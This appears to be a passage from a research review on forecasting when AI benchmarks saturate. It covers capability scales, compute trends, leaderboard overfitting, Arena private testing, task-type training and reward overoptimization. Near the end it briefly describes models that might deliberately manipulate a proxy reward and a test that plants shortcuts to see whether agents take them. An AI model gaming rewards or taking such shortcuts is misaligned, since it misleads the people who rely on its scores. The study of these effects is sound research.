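The slope reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks range in difficulty. Suppose that each task has its own difficulty on the capability scale, and that a model solves every task below its capability and fails every task above it. The model's score is then the share of tasks whose difficulty is below C. If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal bell curve, with center D and width w, that share is

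score = σ((C − D)/w)

This is the capability-score equation with α = 1/w, so the time from 10% to 90% is 4.39w/g. Doubling the spread of difficulty doubles the time. A slope of α = 5 means a width of 0.2, or a standard deviation of 0.36 units. Real models also fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, which flattens the curve further, so 1/α is an upper limit on the spread of task difficulty.

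A broader benchmark takes longer to saturate but is less sensitive to small differences between models. With a slope of 5, two models 0.1 units apart score about 12 points apart near the middle of the scale. With a slope of 2.5, they score about 6 points apart, and by the standard-error formula the benchmark needs four times as many questions to separate them.

The benchmark histories above give rough estimates of real slopes. Rising from 50% to 90% takes a capability gain of ln 9/α, where α is the slope, so the slope is ln 9 divided by the best models' gain over that period. The table assumes that the best models gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterward. For GPQA Diamond, the calculation first adjusts the scores for the 25% expected from guessing.

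| Benchmark | Months from 50% to 90% | Capability gain (units) | Implied slope | Months from 10% to 90% at 0.59 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 20 | 1.12 | 2.3 | 39 |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 17 | 0.98 | 2.3 | 40 |
| MATH | 27 | 0.93 | 2.4 | 38 |
| HumanEval | 14 | 0.44 | 5.0 | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | at most 7 | at most 0.40 | at least 5.5 | at most 16 |

The slopes differ by a factor of more than two, so not knowing a benchmark's slope adds as much error to a forecast as missing the doubling of g in 2024. The slopes also affect how the raw times should be interpreted. GPQA Diamond took 20 months and MATH took 27, but only because progress was faster for GPQA Diamond, which required a slightly larger capability gain from the best models.

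A benchmark can have a high implied slope even if its tasks differ widely in difficulty. If developers train heavily on tasks like those in ARC-AGI-2, its scores rise faster than general capability does. The equation has no separate term for this targeted effort, so the calculated slope is steeper. The slope is also steeper if a benchmark tests a skill, such as mathematics, in which models are improving faster than average.

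To look for signs of targeted effort, Ho and colleagues split 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later into those that major developers had reported in their own publications and those that none had reported, then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with an average p-value of 0.22. This is evidence against a very large general effect, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest one, or a large one on a single test.

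### Computing power and better algorithms

Before researchers had a common capability scale, they tried to forecast benchmark scores from training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. According to Ho and colleagues, David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that scores were moderately predictable from compute. Prediction was especially hard before scores reached the steep part of the S-curve.

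Such forecasts go out of date as algorithms improve, because newer models need less compute to reach the same score. Ho and colleagues separate the two influences with a second equation:

C = k ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the capability gained from scaling up compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three Meta families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, because each family shares one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

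In this equation, ten times more training compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units, or about eight months of progress at the average rate. A developer with a tenfold advantage in compute would therefore saturate a benchmark about eight months before a rival with equally good algorithms. Because the equation uses the logarithm of compute, gaining another eight months would take another tenfold increase.

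If training compute grows by a factor G each year, the rate of progress is

g = k ln(G) + annual rise in b

The sum reaches 0.55 if compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, since 0.168 × ln 4.5 = 0.25. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure is only a rough guide to growth in training compute, because it covers chips for every use and a developer can increase the share that goes into one training run. If training compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, g would be 0.45, at the bottom of the confidence interval.

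Agreement between the two sides of this sum would only weakly support the equation, because Ho and colleagues calculate b as the part of capability that compute does not explain. In their data, the two parts therefore have to add up to roughly the total. The equation is more useful for estimating what would happen if one part changed. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, g would fall to 0.297, and a benchmark with a slope of 5 would take about three years to go from 10% to 90%.

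That estimate is extremely uncertain. The three model families give values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, and estimates of the annual fall in required compute range from zero to 50-fold. At fixed compute, capability might rise by 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the three years could be anywhere from less than two to almost nine. Algorithmic progress might also increase k, in which case its benefit would depend on how much compute a developer has. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

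### Time horizons

Time horizons are easier to interpret than capability units, which have no meaning outside their scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed people on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, then ran AI models on the same tasks. According to Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, METR found that the horizon of the best models doubled every seven months and reached 59 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Ho and colleagues note that METR also saw signs that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

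Time horizons lead to a similar formula for saturation. Suppose that the human working times of a benchmark's tasks are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a normal bell curve. Let v be the standard deviation of that curve, counted in doublings. With v = 2, about two thirds of the tasks take between a quarter of the median time and four times the median. If a model solved every task shorter than its horizon H and failed every longer one, its score would be

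score = Φ((log₂H − m)/v)

where m is the base-2 logarithm of the median time and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The score is 10% when log₂H is 1.28v below m, and 90% when it is 1.28v above. The horizon must therefore double 2.56v times. If each doubling takes d months, the rise from 10% to 90% takes

T = 2.56vd months

With v = 2, this time is 36 months if the doubling time is seven months and about 21 months if it is four. As in the capability-score formula, the time is proportional to the spread of the tasks and inversely proportional to the speed of progress.

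Ho and colleagues related capability to time horizon by fitting horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability and the horizon is in minutes. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so a gain of 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles about every four months. A slope of 5 is equivalent to v = 1.9, for which the time-horizon formula gives 20 months and the other formula gives 19.

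In practice, a model's success rate falls gradually as tasks take humans longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. METR fitted an S-curve to this decline, using the logarithm of task length. Ord found that assuming a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits about equally well.

The choice between these curves has a large effect on predicted saturation dates. On a benchmark whose tasks all take people equally long, a sharp cutoff would make the score jump from 0% to 100% at once. With METR's curve, fitted to the two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon has to double 6.3 times to raise that score from 10% to 90%, which takes 44 months at seven months per doubling. With a constant chance of failure, it has to double 4.5 times, which takes 31 months. Both rises are slow because tasks that take people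 equally long are not equally hard for AI models, so a forecast that considers only the spread of task lengths will predict saturation too early.

### Curves fitted to a single benchmark

A forecaster can also fit a curve to one benchmark's record scores over time, without using other benchmarks. If capability grows steadily, the capability-score equation implies that this curve is logistic, the same S-shape as σ. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses data up to December 2025 to compare a logistic curve, a straight line, and a Gompertz curve (an S-curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly than it leaves its floor). It compares them by AIC, which measures how closely a curve fits and adds a penalty for extra parameters. Lower values are better, and by a common rule of thumb, a difference below 2 is too small to choose between curves.

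| Benchmark | Record scores | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line | Ceiling of best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none |

A logistic curve fits best for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and a straight line fits best for MATH and GSM8K. But the data support a firm choice only for GPQA Diamond, where they rule out a straight line, and for MATH, where they favor one. Each S-curve has four adjustable parameters, which is too many to estimate reliably from seven to ten points.

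The fitted ceilings are unreliable too. HumanEval's 104% is impossible, and a rising straight line also passes 100% eventually. MMLU's 94% matches the ceiling implied by Gema and colleagues' check of the answer keys. GPQA Diamond's 92% looked just as believable at the end of 2025, but GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% nine months later. An independent check of the answer keys is a much better guide to the ceiling than a curve fitted to past scores.

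### Forecasts from low scores

Forecasts are least reliable when a benchmark is new and all the scores are low. For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the equation predicts a score of 0.7% on a test with a slope of 5 and a difficulty of 3.65. If the difficulty is 4.65, it predicts almost zero. These scores are hard to tell apart on a test of a few hundred questions, but if capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the predicted saturation dates are nearly two years apart.

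Early growth helps less than one might expect. With steady progress, the time left until 90% depends only on the logarithm of the odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), at two dates:

time left = time elapsed × (ln 9 − latest log-odds) / (latest log-odds − earlier log-odds)

Both α and g cancel out. Suppose the best score on a 300-question test rises from 2% to 5% in six months. The formula then gives a forecast of another 33 months to reach 90%. But a score of 5% on 300 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points, and raising or lowering the score by that much changes the forecast to 25 or 51 months. If the score had instead risen from 30% to 45%, the forecast would be 22 months, and changing the 45% score by one standard error would move the forecast only to 18 or 28 months.

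The capability score can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Other benchmarks supply g, and similar older benchmarks suggest a plausible slope. But Ho and colleagues write that they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had yet done well on them. Their data ended in November 2025, when FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest tests in the fit. Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4.

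The wrong answer keys in the original Tier 4 made this bias worse because they lowered scores, and low scores raise the equation's estimate of difficulty whatever their cause. Epoch AI's index now corrects for this, but the correction was possible only after the audit, when the best models were already solving more than a third of the problems.

### The September 2024 back-test

Ho and colleagues tested their method by extrapolating the frontier trend as of the start of September 2024, and the forecast for the following year was slightly too low. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September, and every later model that set a new capability record was a reasoning model. The researchers chose this starting date as the worst case, so the test shows how the method performs when the pace of progress changes, not in an average year.

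Epoch AI's later trend lines show that the change was both an initial jump and a faster climb. On September 12, 2024, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. By late February 2025, the gap had grown to 8.3 points. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, the initial jump alone would raise a score of 50% to about 73%, an increase that no extrapolation of earlier scores would have included.

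A forecaster who can't predict such a break might still detect it quickly. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so a forecaster would need more evidence before revising a forecast. On the real data, the method found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024, just below their threshold of 2.

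Progress may have accelerated again since then. *EconoTimes' METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025 (2026)* reports METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own capability index, though the cause remains uncertain. If g for the best models overall also rose 1.9-fold, from 0.59 to 1.1 units a year, a benchmark with a slope of 5 would go from 10% to 90% in nine months.

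### Specialized models and the limits of one number

A single capability score predicts best when models improve at everything together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one common factor explains 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released from 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those after September 2024. The later group has just four models, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

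Other evidence points to specialization. Ho and colleagues' equation predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. The 6-point difference between the two fields equals about five months of progress, so the mathematics score is a better basis for forecasting a mathematics benchmark.

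The arrival of reasoning models shows how large the resulting errors can be. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1-preview that September, the best capability score rose by 5.8 points, or 0.24 units. With the slope of 2.3 estimated above, the GPQA Diamond score should have risen from 59% to about 70%, but the actual score was 78%. Reasoning models were better at this kind of question than their general capability implied, so even a forecaster who had known their overall score in advance would have expected GPQA Diamond to saturate later than it did.

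More detailed equations can account for this. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. A statistical model with one general ability and a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks best predicted held-out answers. They also found that as models grow, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another, which a single capability number cannot represent. Estimating the separate abilities requires many models' answers to each question, which a new benchmark lacks when its builders most need a forecast.

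## Experiments on repeated testing and targeted training

Reusing a test set and training for a particular kind of test can both raise scores beyond what general capability predicts. In experiments, choosing among models by their test scores has usually raised them only slightly, but training on the type of task accounted for a 19-point lead on one mathematics test.

### Choosing the best of many scores

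Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good models on the same questions and reports only the best score. If the models' random errors are independent, the best score is on average 2.5 standard errors above their true accuracy. On a test of 1,000 questions with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points, so the reported score is on average about 3.2 points too high.

The table gives the expected excess for other numbers of models and questions, again at a true accuracy of 80%.

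| Models tested | Excess in standard errors | 198 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.4 points | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.1 points | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.2 points | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 10.9 points | 4.9 points | 1.5 points |

This kind of luck affects rankings more than saturation dates. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, a score near 80% rises by about 0.8 points for every 0.01 units of capability, so an excess of 3.2 points equals 0.04 units, or less than a month of progress at 0.59 units a year. The date shifts more on small tests with a wide spread of difficulty. On a test like GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions and a slope of 2.3, choosing the best of 100 models would make saturation appear about four months earlier.

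### Error bounds for repeated testing

This calculation assumes that the developer chose all the models before seeing any scores. In that case, a standard bound limits the error of every score at once. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give it as

P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

where k is the number of models and n the number of questions. With 100 models and 1,000 questions, all 100 scores are within 6.4 points of the truth with 95% probability. With 10,000 models the figure is 8.0 points. The bound is looser than the average excess in the table because it covers bad luck and holds for any level of accuracy.

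Developers usually look at a score, change the model and test again, so each new model depends on the test questions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that reusing the test set this way invalidates the usual guarantee that test scores reflect performance on new data.

Blum and Hardt demonstrate the danger with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits k random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each question. The kept sheets match the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, on a leaderboard with 4,000 questions, as in their simulation, 400 random sheets would give a majority vote that scores about 57%, although its accuracy on new questions is still 50%. The best single sheet would score only about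 52%.

Their remedy, the Ladder, gives competitors less information by announcing a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point, for example, the announced score can improve at most about 100 times. This limits how many different models a competitor's strategy can lead to, so the ordinary bound can cover all of them.

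| Situation | Worst-case error grows as | Effect of going from 100 to 10,000 models | Questions needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models chosen in advance | √(log k / n) | 1.4 times larger | 4 times as many |
| Models adapted to scores, ordinary leaderboard | √(k / n) | 10 times larger | 4 times as many |
| Models adapted to scores, Ladder | (log k / n)^(1/3) | 1.3 times larger | 8 times as many |

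The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, not every submission. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee a worst-case error that shrinks faster than √(log k / n). Competitors with several accounts weaken the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Against a team with 30 accounts, like Baidu's in the ImageNet case, the organizers would need 30 times as many questions for the same guarantee.

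Real competitors seem to overfit to the leaderboard far less than the attacker does. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions by 200 teams in a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests. The rankings hardly changed. The ordinary leaderboard was already accurate to within the expected noise, so the Ladder had little overfitting to prevent.

### New test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

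If years of reuse had inflated models' scores on a benchmark, the models should do worse on new questions of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by repeating the process used to build two image benchmarks. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and had online workers check them using nearly the same instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures in ten categories.

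Every model did worse on the new images. Scores fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
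| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

Recht and colleagues split the fall in a model's score into the effect of test-set reuse, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error is about one point. To separate reuse from difficulty, they compared models of different ages. Designers of later models had seen more results on the old images, so reuse should have inflated those models' scores most. Later models' gains over earlier ones would then have been smaller on the new images than on the old ones.

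Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old images went with a larger gain on the new ones, 1.1 points for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Reusing the old images therefore did not explain the progress. The experiment could not rule out a form of overfitting that raises all models' scores equally, since that would not change how the models compare.

A difference in difficulty is the more likely cause of the fall in accuracy. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. The versions differed in how many workers had agreed that an image showed its category. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original in the version with the least agreement and 2.1 points above it in the version with the most. This 14-point range is about as wide as the range among all the post-AlexNet neural networks they tested.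 But worker agreement does not fully explain the result, because agreement was slightly higher on the hardest new version (73%) than on the original images (71%).

A simple model shows how harder images can lower every score and leave the ranking almost intact. Suppose each image has a difficulty and each model has a skill s. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, accuracy is

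Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Raising μ lowers every model's accuracy, but a more skilled model still scores higher. Near the top of the scale the curve is flat, which helps to explain why the best CIFAR-10 model lost 3 points while the random-features model, which started at 85.6%, lost 12.5.

For forecasters, the difference in difficulty between the two test sets matters more than the effect of test-set reuse, which the experiment was designed to detect. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the original ImageNet test set to 90% on the new one, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. Small decisions about which questions to include can move a benchmark's saturation date by years, even when builders follow the same written procedure.

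### Kaggle competitions and similar models

Kaggle contests avoid the problem of unequal difficulty because the organizers split one test set into a public part, which teams use during the contest, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared results on the two parts in about a hundred contests. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public ranking was a remarkably good guide to the private one. Since both parts come from the same source, this is also evidence against the uniform inflation that the ImageNet experiment could not rule out.

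Repeated selection still does some harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for the best settings of a learning algorithm. In about 40% of the searches, continuing to select by validation score led at least once to a choice that did worse on fresh data than an earlier one.

One reason for the mild effects is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. All 66 models labeled the same 28% of images correctly and the same 5% incorrectly.

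Chance inflates the best score less when models tend to make the same errors. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, an agreement of 85% implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' errors. With that correlation, the expected excess from choosing the best of 100 models falls from 2.5 standard errors to 1.6.

Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Under the ordinary bound, they could test about 257,000 models chosen in advance, and accounting for similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. Other explanations may apply. Researchers who pay attention only to new records behave somewhat like the Ladder, and a test with many categories is harder to exploit than one with two.

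These results are less reassuring for the small tests in use today. ImageNet's validation set has about 250 times as many items as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. At 80% accuracy on 198 questions, a single model's score has a margin of error of more than 5 points, even before testing many models adds further error. Four-option multiple-choice questions also protect less against overfitting from repeated testing than ImageNet's thousand categories do.

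### Training on the type of task

Training on material that resembles the test has a much larger effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models, which are models before the final training that turns them into assistants, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report including instructions and question-answer material in early training. Their equation for accuracy was

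A = a × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is training compute, r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ measures the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the test of school word problems.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly and newer ones gained little, leaving a small difference between them that was not statistically significant. Giving the extra training only to older models recreated a lead like the one newer models had held.

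Leaked questions could also have produced newer models' original lead on MMLU, so the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the evaluator picks out the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models did have a lead. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. The newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers dropped the lettered options, so much of that lead came from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than wider knowledge.

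Training on hundreds of thousands of worked problems may teach a model real mathematics, so the newer models' higher GSM8K scores may reflect greater mathematical ability. Equal scores after equal training show that task data could explain the newer models' advantage, but not that the advantage was useless.

Training on the task also distorts rankings and measured progress. After the adjustment, models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K (at most 21) and 4.8 on MMLU (at most 16). The improvement since November 2023 in the best scores at each level of compute shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size. That figure comes from open base models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it does not directly apply to the models that set records. But it shows that raw scores can rise mostly because of better preparation for the test.

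Scores are easier to forecast when all models receive the same training for the test. After training on 64,000 examples, compute explained 95% of the variation in the older models' MMLU scores, up from 63%. Scores also began to rise above guessing at about a sixteenth of the compute needed without this training. A forecaster who trains small models this way may therefore see a trend that their raw scores don't show. The method requires access to the models and suitable training material, which may not exist for a new benchmark.

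Developers now build such material for agent tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for agents that work through the command line. The researchers compared all of them with 3,251 test items, including those in three versions of Terminal-Bench, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar content. Such a check can find copied questions but cannot remove the advantage of practicing the same type of work, which is the purpose of the training.

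### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users submit a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the decided votes between them. Because users keep writing new prompts, the leaderboard might seem hard to overfit.

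Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

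How much this selection raised scores is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports inconsistent gains: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. An independent calculation supports that order of magnitude. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

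Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model to LMArena twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two. LMArena correctly replies that the difference is within the margin of error, but a company that can withhold the lower score can still use such noise to get a better rank. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap slightly larger than noise alone would normally produce.

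As LMArena argues, new votes remove the part of a lead that is due to luck. For companies that test more than 10 versions at once, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes after release. But new votes do not remove a real advantage in pleasing Arena's users, which LMArena regards as an improvement in the model. That view is fair if the purpose is to predict Arena votes, but less fair if readers take the score as a measure of general ability.

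Training on Arena data can create that advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. Some prompts also recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of Arena data and other material, then tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts with an AI judge.

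| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale if users voted like the AI judge. LMArena objects that users may vote differently, and that the experiment therefore provides little evidence about Arena itself. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. Even if the true gain were a quarter as large, it would still be several times LMArena's estimate for private testing.

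### Reward overoptimization curves

None of these experiments varied optimization pressure in small steps to see when a higher score stops indicating a better model. The clearest measurements of that kind come from chatbot training, where developers often use the score from a reward model as a proxy for what people want. A reward model learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

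Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgments than they could practically collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

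They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher proxy scores. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from those of the original model, the researchers used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n selection,

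d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score G, which starts at 0, followed a different curve for each method:

- Best-of-n selection: G = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α represents the initial benefit of optimization and β the growing damage from the proxy's errors. Both constants depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) under best-of-n selection and at d = e^(α/β − 1) under reinforcement learning before falling.

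An invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25 shows the pattern for best-of-n selection. It assumes the proxy score rises by a constant 1.2 per unit of d, because Gao and colleagues found the rise to be roughly linear.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

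Here the gold score peaks at about 150 answers, while the proxy score keeps rising. The distance d grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n, like the excess from choosing the best of many test scores.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so they withstood more optimization. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy faster; versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance.

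*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for it.

### Applying the curves to benchmarks

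A benchmark score is a proxy too, and Gao and colleagues describe overfitting to a finite test as a special case of the same problem. Their analysis of random error applies directly. If true quality and error both follow bell curves, the share of a high scorer's lead that is real is, on average,

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Suppose the true scores of a developer's candidate models have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test has a standard error of 1.26 points. True differences between the models then account for 4/(4 + 1.6), or 71%, of the variance in their test scores. A model that scores 5 points above the average candidate is probably about 3.6 points better. Random error therefore exaggerates progress, but under these assumptions a model with a higher score is always better on average, however many models the developer tests.

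Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score to another cause, mainly that optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. An optimizer has fewer ways to exploit a fixed answer key, and the ImageNet experiment found no such reversal. AI judges, human voters and automatic checks of an agent's work are easier to exploit because an answer can satisfy them without achieving the goal. The Arena-trained models may be an example, but their flat MMLU scores show only that the gains did not extend to academic questions, not that the answers got worse.

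The curves cannot predict how far a particular benchmark score will drift from the ability it is meant to measure. Their constants are specific to particular reward models, and reinforcement learning covers a much greater distance d than best-of-n selection for the same gain, so d cannot be used to compare the strength of different methods. For a public benchmark, nobody outside the AI companies knows how many versions they tried or what they trained on, and there is no gold score to compare with. The experiment also used a model in place of human judges, so it left out how people's choices differ from what they want.

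Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might fail for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the models they tested were too weak to do. *BAITBENCH* tests agents for related behavior by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measuring whether agents take them. A jump in scores after an agent discovers a shortcut would not follow a smooth curve fitted to earlier models.

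Replacing all of a benchmark's questions removes the luck in a selected score, because the random errors on the new questions are independent of the old ones. But a model that has trained on thousands of similar tasks will keep its advantage, because it will also do better on new questions of that type.

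## Evidence on leaked test questions

Memorizing test questions gives a model a narrower advantage than practicing on similar tasks, and that advantage usually shrinks or disappears when the questions change. Researchers have measured the effect by planting test questions in training data, writing replacement tests, and prompting models to recite answers. Planted questions raised small models' scores by more than 50 points, but only a very large leak would bring a benchmark's saturation forward by more than a few months.

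### How test questions reach a model

Most public benchmarks are on the web, where developers collect training text and people discuss the questions in their own words. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes an attempt to remove all MATH problems from a training set by matching strings of text. Because people discuss these problems on several websites, the researchers could not rule out that reworded versions remained.

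Code benchmarks can leak through the projects their tasks come from. Each SWE-bench Verified task is a real bug that programmers have fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The fix and the release notes are public, so a model can learn the answer even if its developer never downloads the benchmark.

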